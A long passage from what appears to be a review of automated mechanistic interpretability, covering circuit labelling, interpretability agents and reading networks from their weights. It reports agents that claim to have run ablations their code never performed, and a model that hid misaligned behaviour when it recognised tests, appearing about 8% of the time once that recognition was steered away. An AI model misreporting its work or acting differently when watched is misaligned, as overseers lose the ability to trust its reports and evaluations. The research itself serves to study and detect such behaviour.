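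If a feature nearly always peaks on the same meaningful word, such as "Texas", the software labels it with that word. It classifies a feature that peaks on several related words as a broader concept, and one that is active over much of the prompt, without concentrating on any word, as a relationship. If a feature in a later layer peaks on words like "is" and "the", the software looks for the next meaningful word. One such feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt and could have been mistaken for a detector of that word. Across the probes, it fired on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the software labelled it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name are grouped into a supernode.

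Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can trace any label back to the measurement that produced it. But the rules are tuned to this setting. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on those thresholds. The list of function words covers only English.

They tested the labels by swapping one answer for another in Gemma 2 2B, much as Lindsey and colleagues had swapped Texas for California in Claude. They suppressed the supernodes for one state, amplified those for another and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They let attention change during these tests. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the swap worked 40 times using automatic labels and 38 times using labels that people had given the Texas graph. The starting state's labels were automatic in both cases.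 Using random features from the same layers never worked, and using the most influential features regardless of label worked at most six times.

Across all pairs of states the success rate was 72.8%, and it varied widely on other subjects.

| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
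| Founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In three of the four subjects, steering with random features suppressed the original answer more than steering with the labelled ones did, but the random features seldom produced the intended new answer. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that the features are labelled correctly.

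These rates are generous because Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if any of their attempts worked. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of the supernodes for the city, the state and the capital, and searched for a better steering strength when the default failed. Steering all three kinds together was often not the best choice. Leaving out the supernodes for the starting item raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the three form a simple chain in which each step supports the next.

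### Whether anyone has tested the connections

All three systems label groups of nodes. Explaining how neurons work together also requires describing how one group affects another, and none of the three studies scored such descriptions.

ADAG comes closest, because it calculates a weight for each edge between neurons and its diagrams show the strongest edges between supernodes. But its descriptions come from the profiles, which run from the input tokens to a neuron and from the neuron to the output, so they leave out which other supernodes lie in between. The ablations measured changes in the model's answer, so they tested whether "Dallas Texas" matters for "Austin" but not whether it acts through any particular supernode.

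Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their annotator ignores each feature's layer and token, and the influence between features. It would produce the same groups even if someone reversed every arrow in the graph. When the researchers intervened on the intermediate step, they measured only the final answer.

Birardi and Paulo's swaps could provide evidence about connections between features. If amplifying only the features for Texas makes the model say "Austin", the model must have some link from the state to its capital. But amplifying features labelled "Say (Austin)" can produce the same answer without any such link, and the overall success rates include both kinds of swap. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have fully identified the mechanism.

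Testing an edge between supernodes would take one more measurement. Suppose a graph attributes 3 of the Texas supernode's 4 units of activation to the Dallas supernode. Switching off the Dallas features in the real model should then leave the Texas features at about 1. Ameisen and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison for single features, so the experiment is feasible. Even if accurate, strong edges from two supernodes to a third don't show whether the third needs both or would respond to either.

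### Whether a full explanation is worth the cost

Automatic labelling greatly reduces the work in part of circuit research, but some researchers doubt that complete explanations are worth pursuing. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest methods first.

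The team came to think that the apparent impact of its new approach was the strongest argument for the change. Newer models also showed more behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested, and ambitious work, including the team's own, had progressed less than the team had hoped. Dictionaries of features still had large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret, and models built to be interpretable seemed unlikely ever to be cheap enough at the frontier. Much of the behaviour that now matters spans long chains of reasoning and many tool calls, while most circuits explain a single token.

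In the team's leading example, partial understanding was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on some of Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. To weaken this recognition, Anthropic researchers computed a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers did not trace a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, also used this example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

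DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, but calls it "one bet among several" and proposes judging it by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely a dictionary reproduces activations. The tasks can include tests of understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model or predicting the result of an intervention.

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and wrong assumptions can go unnoticed for a long time. Looking at the mechanism can expose many of them at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. Gao also argues that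 a method which works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a future model, and that someone who knows why it works is more likely to foresee the failure.

As a sign of progress, Gao points out that each of the 26 attention heads in the indirect object circuit has 64 channels, while OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained new models to be simple rather than explaining an existing one. Gao also thinks the field has good ways to measure progress, such as replacing a model's real activations with ones simulated from their explanations and checking that the model still performs well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest measures available, which Gao sees as room for improvement.

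A commenter on Gao's post found the goal unclear. The commenter argued that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Even a reasonably strong argument is difficult, in the commenter's view, because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. The commenter asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if it aims only to be more reliable than simpler methods.

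Other replies object to judging research by its immediate use. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, warns that researchers who keep only the internal methods that beat simple baselines on a chosen metric will drop work that teaches them how models function. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that the field has produced useful results. One example is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. This discovery led to better designs for another kind of language model.

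The pragmatic team has the stronger case when researchers can already name and measure a behaviour, because they can try a simple method first and trace a circuit only if that fails. The harmful medical advice was such a behaviour. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to find neurons that changed it dramatically, but they did not compare these neurons with a steering vector made from a few contrasting prompts, so it isn't known whether tracing and labelling the circuit achieved anything that the simpler method would not have.

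## Agents that run experiments to explain a circuit

Labelling systems such as ADAG take the same measurements for every neuron and then write labels. People who study circuits choose experiments as they go, forming a guess from one result and then designing the next experiment to test it. A language model can also work this way if software runs the experiments it requests and returns the results. Researchers call such a system an agent. OpenAI's 2023 proposal depended on a system like this.

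### Testing guesses about single neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind, which studied image models. MAIA was built around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, whereas a 2023 forerunner could explore only with text. It wrote short programs that found the 15 photographs on which a neuron fired most strongly, generated new images from a description, or edited existing ones. If a neuron fired on a pet wearing a bow tie, for example, MAIA could generate an image of a child wearing one to test whether the pet mattered.

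The team tested MAIA's descriptions on neurons from three image models. Another language model wrote prompts for images that should activate the neuron if the description was right, and the team measured whether the images did. MAIA did better than an earlier system that labelled a fixed set of images, and often about as well as human experts. But it still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from very few images. To limit the bias, the team let MAIA ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which had not been shown the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of images had in common. SAIA, a later agent described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), had similar tools but could write its experiments more freely.

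Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied the loop to features in language models. To test a description of a feature, their system, InterpAgent, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. It revises the description when these predictions fail. One feature that had seemed to represent knowledge about technology turned out to respond mainly to informal French.

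InterpAgent revises its description of a feature over up to four rounds. One of the revisions ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote them. This is weaker evidence for revising than it looks, because if four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would still rank first 80% of the time. InterpAgent finds and explains single features rather than circuits.

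### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues built an agent to explain circuits whose components researchers had already identified. They chose six, including the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The smallest completes acronyms and has eight attention heads. The largest, in Llama 7B, tracks which object is in which box and has 64 heads.

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component at a time. It can look up where a head attends, patch activations between prompts of its own design, and apply the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output into next-token predictions as if it came from the last layer. In each round it interprets the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and requests experiments to tell them apart. After the agent has studied every component, Claude groups them by their descriptions without running more experiments.

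In one run, the agent studied a name mover, a head that copies the right name to the end of the sentence. The agent noticed that the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything, and offered five explanations. To test whether the verb mattered, it tried sentences such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It concluded that the head picks out human recipients in social situations, and that the head's output encodes structure rather than a particular name. The second claim is doubtful, because in the agent's own logit-lens results the head strongly promoted whichever name it attended to.

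Haklay and colleagues scored the explanations by having GPT-5 match each one to a description from the original study. For comparison, they tried a *one-shot* system that ran a fixed set of experiments, gave Claude all the results at once and asked for an explanation. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 for each analysis of a component, yet it did no better overall than the one-shot system. Both came fairly close to the published explanations.

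However, an imprecise explanation can pass the matching test. GPT-5 chose from two to seven descriptions, so an explanation only had to resemble the right one more than the others. The test also didn't score the agent on trying its hypotheses on new sentences, which the one-shot system couldn't do.

### When the published answer is wrong, or already known

The agent sometimes had good reason to disagree with the published explanations. An earlier study had described one head in the language model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

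The box-tracking circuit had similar problems. The original paper labelled 40 heads as ones that find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. On 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the right object only 2% of the time, and another most strongly promoted a *wrong* object 66% of the time. An agent that described these heads accurately would be marked down for disagreeing with the label.

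Agreement can be misleading too, because the model behind the agent may have been trained on the original paper. Without running any experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the indirect object circuit, including the layer and index of most heads and what each type of head does. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task and rarely used the paper's terms. Its explanations also contained mistakes, which made the memorisation easy to miss. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit.

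Claude did not recall the box-tracking study, but it could guess an algorithm much like the published one from one example prompt. A model that answers such a prompt has to link each object to its box, find the right box and copy its object, so one can outline a plausible algorithm with little evidence.

To find out how much Claude relied on experiments, the researchers mixed their results with noise:

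result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Claude received the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. If Claude had been reciting from memory, the noise should have made little difference. On the indirect object circuit, both systems' scores barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell sharply when α rose above 0.7.

The flat part of the curve could reflect memory, or Claude may have recovered the pattern despite the noise. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that probability to "lamp". At α = 0.6, "lamp" has 0.54 and "Mary" has about 0.36. One such result is misleading, but over ten prompts the false peaks would fall on ten unrelated words, while the smaller peak would always fall on the recipient's name.

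The sharp fall shows that memory alone can't explain the scores. But having read about the circuit may still have helped Claude explain it, because a model might rely on a remembered answer until the results plainly contradict it.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. The researchers made separate swaps for the weights that determine where a head looks and those that determine what it moves. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

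distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√J_look + √J_move)

where each J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the swap shifts the next-token probabilities.

A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

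(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5, and one with the distances swapped scores −0.5. The table gives average scores for five of the six circuits. It leaves out the circuit for comparing years because that circuit includes MLPs, and the method works only on attention heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
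| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automatic systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but neither consistently beat the other. Results varied a lot between runs. The best of the agent's 15 groupings for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published groups. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, but on the Pythia-160M circuit, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

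The score is useful for choosing between runs, though Haklay and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. It tests whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of them is correct. A group of name movers labelled "heads that detect commas" would score just as well as one with the right label. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if they do different things.

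### Circuits with an answer key

To test agents on unpublished circuit explanations, which they can't have memorised, Khan and colleagues built the benchmark AgenticInterpBench from 84 InterpBench transformers, small networks trained to follow known programs. They left out the indirect object task and used the programs to label the roles of all 163 components in the circuits.

Each component has a written description and one of five tags. An MLP can be an *indicator*, which detects a property of a token, a *mapper*, which transforms a value, or a *combiner*, which merges several. A head is either an *aggregator*, which summarises several positions, or a *router*, which moves information from one position to another. The agent, called HyVE (for "hypothesise, validate, explain"), receives five examples of the network's inputs and outputs and the names of the components. For each component,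 it works through three stages:

1. *Observe*: it writes and runs code to record the component's activations or attention on various inputs.
2. *Hypothesise*: it proposes what the component computes. It doesn't yet have the list of tags, so it can't simply choose the most likely one.
3. *Validate*: it designs an intervention, such as ablation or patching, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it goes back to the second stage, and it can try up to three hypotheses.

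HyVE then tags every component and describes the whole task. In the network that computes the running fraction of x's, it found that the first MLP's output for an x was about 2.65 units away from its output for another letter, while outputs for the other letters differed from one another by at most 0.07. HyVE concluded that the MLP marks each x, and patching confirmed this.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Separate runs of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the written answers, and the team kept the lower grade.

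| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components tagged correctly | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they seem. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 heads, 32 are aggregators. Tagging every MLP as a mapper and every head as an aggregator, without running the network, would therefore be right 64% of the time. Qwen's 67% is only slightly better. The quality of the descriptions is a better measure, and even the best models scored only about 0.6 on it.

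Identifying the task may not require studying the circuit either, because the agent has examples of inputs and outputs. When the team removed the validation stage, the share of tasks identified correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Claude Code used the same language model and received the same information, but had no set procedure to follow. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified as many tasks as HyVE, though it did worse on tags and descriptions.

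### Where the loop fails

The agents were usually better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, a researcher rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations, and GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored lower, with people rating GPT-5.4's best at 1.71 out of 2 and Claude's at 1.24. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its good plans produced no usable evidence. Common errors included giving arrays the wrong shape and miscounting positions because of the extra token at the start of the text.

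HyVE's account of the attention head in the running-fraction network shows how a weak test can miss a mistake. HyVE correctly said that the head computes the fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to all positions so far. On the input "x a c x", a head that averaged the marks only at the x's would give 1 at the last letter, where the right answer is 1/2. The planned test was to replace the head's output with its average. That would disrupt the answer under either account, so it could show only that the head mattered.

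A person reviewing an agent's work therefore has to check both whether the agent ran each experiment and what that experiment could rule out. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Chenhao Tan, describes agents that claim to have performed ablations when their code shows that they didn't. Tan thinks the bottleneck moved in 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. Running the experiments for all 84 circuits cost only $34 to $148, depending on which of the three commercial models was used.

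### Adding three numbers in Llama 3

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on part of an ordinary language model, the circuit that Llama 3 8B uses for sums of the form A + B + C. Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues published the circuit in 2025, after the reported training cut-offs of the models behind the agent. The published work didn't give a role for each component, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles with interventions on 99 sums.

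They selected ten components, including some chosen to be misleading. For example, the logit lens on the last MLP put the right answer in its top five predictions for 57% of the sums, but removing this MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. By contrast, removing the head that carries the first number to the end of the prompt cut accuracy to 19%.

Another head carries the third number only as a backup. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE first guessed that this head was a main route for the number. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, so HyVE rejected the guess and proposed that the head was a backup for two others. Removing all three lowered accuracy more than removing only those two. The loop helped here because the first result led directly to a test that a fixed list of single ablations would not have included.

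Three people rated the final descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, did by far the worst here. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the logit lens linked the two. The test covered only ten components from one circuit, so the exact order of the models means little. But the reversal suggests that success on small, constructed networks doesn't guarantee success on a model with backup components and misleading signals.

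### Newer models, tested on single features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones based on Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The task was narrower than explaining a circuit. Given a concept such as Portuguese text, the agent had to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write its own texts and measure which features fired on them. For instance, to tell a feature for Portuguese text from one for talk about Portugal, it could compare a Portuguese sentence with an English one about the language.

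Across 20 concepts, the features chosen by the best agents were almost as good as those chosen by experts at telling texts about the concept from similar texts, scoring 93 out of 100 against 99. The agents' features did much worse when the researchers amplified them to see whether Gemma would write about the concept. The best agent's features scored 31, and the experts' scored 58. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

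The set-up may partly explain the gap in steering. The agents could measure a feature's activations but couldn't amplify it before submitting it, and some of the expert features came from a public list of features already known to steer well. Models with greater general ability tended to score higher (the rank correlation with a broad index was 0.80), so later models will probably do better. It is harder to predict how much better they would be at explaining circuits, because that also requires explaining how a circuit's parts interact.

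### Explaining what passes between components

Neither of the two circuit studies scored such an account. Haklay and colleagues' agent analyses each component independently, and the later grouping stage does not describe what one group of similar components passes to another. HyVE also analyses components one at a time, but it uses its earlier conclusions as it goes, which presumably helped it find the backup head in Llama. At the end, it writes a sentence or two on how information flows through the circuit. Khan and colleagues use this summary as a step towards describing the task, and they grade only the task description.

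An agent could therefore describe both parts of the running-fraction network correctly, get the connection between them wrong, and lose no points. It might claim, for example, that the head reads the letters directly instead of the MLP's marks. The programs behind AgenticInterpBench already specify which component uses which, so the benchmark could test connections by having the agent predict what happens when a researcher changes what one component passes to another and holds everything else fixed.

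*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) starts from the connections between features instead. Its system answers questions about a model by moving through an attribution graph from feature to feature, over several steps if necessary. It uses several language-model agents, which need no extra training because each kind of question comes with written instructions and suitable tools, such as one for steering features.

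One task was to detect when a probe of a model's activations relies on something irrelevant. For example, a probe for a person's occupation might respond to words that reveal their sex. Another was a secret-word task like the one used to test activation oracles. On both tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or beat specialized methods that don't use the graph.

This is evidence that agents can get useful answers from attribution graphs without an expert spending hours reading them. But a correct answer doesn't show that the agent understood the path through the graph. In the secret-word task, a single feature labelled with the word could reveal the answer even if the agent misread every edge leading to that feature.

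## What the weights say about connections

To see what one component passes to another, an agent has to run the model, and each run covers only one text, but the weights are the same for every text. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour on every input. So in principle, someone could work out from the weights alone which neurons affect which, even for inputs that nobody has tried.

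### Multiplying two neurons' weights

The simplest calculation is the virtual weight between two neurons, which is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights, v, and the later one's input weights, w. In a stream with only three dimensions, v might be (1, 0, 2) and w might be (0.5, 1, −1), which gives

v · w = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) + (2 × −1) = −1.5

The result is negative, so the earlier neuron inhibits the later one. If the earlier neuron's activation is 4, it lowers the later neuron's input by 6.

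OpenAI's 2023 release for GPT-2 included lists of the upstream and downstream neurons with the most positive and most negative connections to a given neuron. The documentation, which Ecosyste.ms has a copy of, defines the connection between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in a later layer. Bills and colleagues credit Mossing for a viewer for these weights and Nick Cammarata for finding interesting connections between neurons.

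We can also compare a neuron's own two sets of weights, w and v. If they point in roughly the same direction, the neuron strengthens whatever it detects. If they point in opposite directions, the neuron weakens it.

The same kind of multiplication can show how a neuron affects an attention head. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* used patterns in the weights to identify several roles that neurons play in simple circuits, one of which is to deactivate heads. A neuron can do this by drawing a head's attention to the marker at the start of the text, away from tokens that matter. Let W be the matrix with which the head scores pairs of tokens, and k the stream at the start marker. Leaving out rescaling, a neuron with activation a adds

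a · (vᵀ · W · k)

to the marker's score. Suppose ten tokens have equal scores and the neuron raises the marker's score by 3. The marker's share of the attention rises from 10% to 69%, which leaves 31% for the other nine tokens.

### Why a large connection may do nothing

A model may use a connection at a very different strength from its dot product, or never use it at all. One reason is rescaling. Before an MLP reads the stream, the model divides the stream by a number, c, that measures its size at that token. The earlier neuron's contribution to the later one is therefore

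a · (v · w) / c

If the activation is 4 and the dot product is −1.5, this is −6 when c is 1 and −0.6 when c is 10.

The effect of a contribution also depends on the later neuron's other inputs, because the neuron applies a nonlinear function to the total. Suppose this function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. If the other inputs add up to −5, a contribution of 3 brings the total to −2 and the activation stays at zero. If they add up to 1, the same contribution raises the activation from 1 to 4.

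When two neurons act at different tokens, an attention head has to carry the signal between them. The head multiplies v by a fixed matrix, M, and scales the result by α, the share of its attention that goes from the later token to the earlier one. Again leaving out rescaling, the contribution is

a · α · (w · Mv)

The weights determine M, but α depends on the text. A signal from GPT-2 small's first MLP to its last can also take any of 13¹¹ routes, or about 1.8 trillion, because it can pass through one of 12 heads or none in each of the 11 attention layers between them. This count leaves out routes through other neurons, which have no fixed strength because those neurons may be active on one text and inactive on the next.

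An attention head computes each token's share of attention by dividing a number for that token by a total over all the tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) argues that this total stays close to its average, and so can be approximated, in heads that attend broadly and depend little on what the tokens are. The paper estimates the totals from a sample text, then combines several such heads in GPT-2 small into one linear summary of how the surrounding text affects later neurons. It uses this summary to find first-layer neurons that respond to context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method relies mostly on the weights but still needs the sample text.

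### Connections that exist by accident

Superposition creates another problem, which is easiest to see in the tiny network that stored five properties in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Suppose a later layer reads each property along the direction in which the network stores it, and every direction has length 1. Each property then has a connection of 1 to its own reader. But neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each property also has a connection of 0.31 to the readers of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the readers of the other two.

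Only one of the five connections from each property is useful. The other four are by-products of superposition. Researchers at Anthropic called such connections *interference weights* in work published in 2025. The network can mostly cancel their effects. If each reader subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero, a single active property no longer triggers its neighbours' readers. A false signal still gets through when both neighbours of an absent property are active, but that seldom happens if the properties are rare.

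Someone who had only the weights would see a connection of −0.81, nearly as large as the useful one, between two properties that may never occur together. A large model stores far more properties, so accidental connections could easily outnumber useful ones.

Transcoders solve part of the problem, because paths between their features bypass the neurons' nonlinear functions. In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used this to split one feature's influence on another into an activation, which depends on the input, and a product of weights, which is the same for every text. A researcher only has to calculate the product once, though paths through attention heads still depend on which tokens the heads attend to.

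Interference remains, because transcoder features share the same residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues reduced it by taking account of which features are active together. If w is the fixed connection from a source feature to a target feature, and E stands for an average over many texts, the adjusted connection is

w · E[a_source · a_target] / E[a_target]

A connection of 2 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A connection of 0.5 becomes 1.5 if the source's activation is always 3 when the target is active. The adjusted values give a much better idea of which connections the model uses, but calculating them requires recorded activations, so they depend on the choice of texts. A connection that matters only in rare situations could disappear from the list along with the accidental ones.

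### What a language model can read from weights

Atkinson asked why researchers don't train a model to turn weights into an interpretation. Much of the work on this idea had tried to recover general facts about a network, such as its training settings and test performance, which can be done without tracing any connections.

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could read another network's weights, edit them and write new networks, all without gradient descent. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, Astra recognised Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway from the weights of networks trained to play them. Astra also named the shape that an image-generating network produced and the language that a tiny transformer had trained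 on.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separates what Astra could do with the weights from what required more. In the game experiment, Astra had no Python environment and couldn't run the network. But the prompt explained what each input channel stood for, such as moving objects, obstacles or reward targets, and the first layer's weights corresponded directly to positions on the game's grid. Knowing which weights respond to a ball and where the ball is makes Pong much easier to recognise.

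In another test, Astra had to identify which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It couldn't tell from the weights alone, but it could when it was also allowed to look at the models' attention patterns, which exist only when a model runs on a text. This would make sense if the difference depended on how information moves between tokens, which the weights only partly determine.

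Ahmed then tested whether such reading involves following signals through a network. In each test, Claude Opus 5.5 read an image classifier with about 125,000 weights and had to say what kind of images the network had learned to classify. Claude had no tools and wasn't given the names of the classes.

| Network trained on | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
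| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| The same, with the outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| The same, with the weights shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 98% | handwritten digits | 80% |
| Fast food | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | CIFAR-10's animals | 70% |

CIFAR-10 is a famous collection of small images in ten classes, and it was Claude's answer in most of these cases. (For the satellite images, Ahmed used a reworded question that asked for a description and made the name optional.)

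Claude found real patterns in the numbers. For example, it worked out that some networks had trained for only about three steps, because the running estimates of variance in their batch-normalisation layers were close to 0.729. By default, these estimates start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each step, so after three steps the starting value still contributes 0.9³, or 0.729.

The reordered network is the most informative case. In the original CIFAR-10 network, the weights into the last layer separate the vehicles, at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, from the animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly found that these four now formed a group, but it named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. Someone who had followed the features from the image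 to the output wouldn't have needed to know the usual order.

Claude noticed that a "dark green" feature in the satellite network increased output 4, and concluded that output 4 meant frogs. The feature did increase output 4, but that output stood for trees.

The sessions also suggest that Claude relied on what it remembered because it had not read every layer closely. By its own account, it read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the ones between. In a network trained on cats and dogs, it looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and reported that the evidence for the classes was strongest at the top of the image, where it assumed the heads and ears were. Across all 78 units, however, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows.

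These were mostly single runs of one model, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't refute the MIT work. They do show that naming a network's task is weak evidence of understanding its connections. Ahmed proposes giving the reader an input and asking for the network's exact output, which would be a better test.

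Language models trained to read weights have come closer to this. Ahmed describes a system called Weight Oracles, in which a fine-tuned language model reads the weights and ordinary code does the calculations that don't involve them. The system simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. But predicting a network's outputs isn't the same as explaining the network, since a computer can produce those outputs perfectly just by running it.

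Others have since tried weight reading with different models. Willison (2026) reported in a blog post that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on a laptop, could interpret the weights in one of the MIT examples, so at least some weight reading doesn't require a frontier model. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on up to 42 tasks, with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The best agents could read small networks and write working control programs without running them. They could not yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall.

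Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved in the MIT work, said in an article carried by Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. According to the article, the examples were also relatively simple, and the networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Barez's explanation fits Ahmed's finding that Claude relied on familiar datasets, though neither shows how Astra reached its answers. If Barez is right, weight reading may work much less well on mechanisms that nobody has described.

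### Repairing a model that repeated itself

The MIT team's best-known result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba language model that often repeated the same reasoning until it reached its token limit. In an initial set of 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the work.

Here, Astra could analyse and change the weights in a Python environment and run Qwen on practice questions for up to 50 rounds, so it didn't rely on the weights alone. *Self-WSP* (2026), a related study, adds that GPT-6 never saw the test questions. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Инк.

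Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the residual stream written by the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. It then weakened that signal by changing 131,072 of Qwen's roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The general idea is easy to illustrate. If d is a direction of length 1 and v is a neuron's output weights, an edit can replace v with

v′ = v − λ · (v · d) · d

where λ sets how much of the direction to remove. With v = (3, 1, 2), d = (1, 0, 0) and λ = 0.5, the new weights are (1.5, 1, 2). The neuron still fires on the same inputs, but it now adds half as much along d and exactly as much as before in every other direction.

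Qwen's scores rose sharply:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
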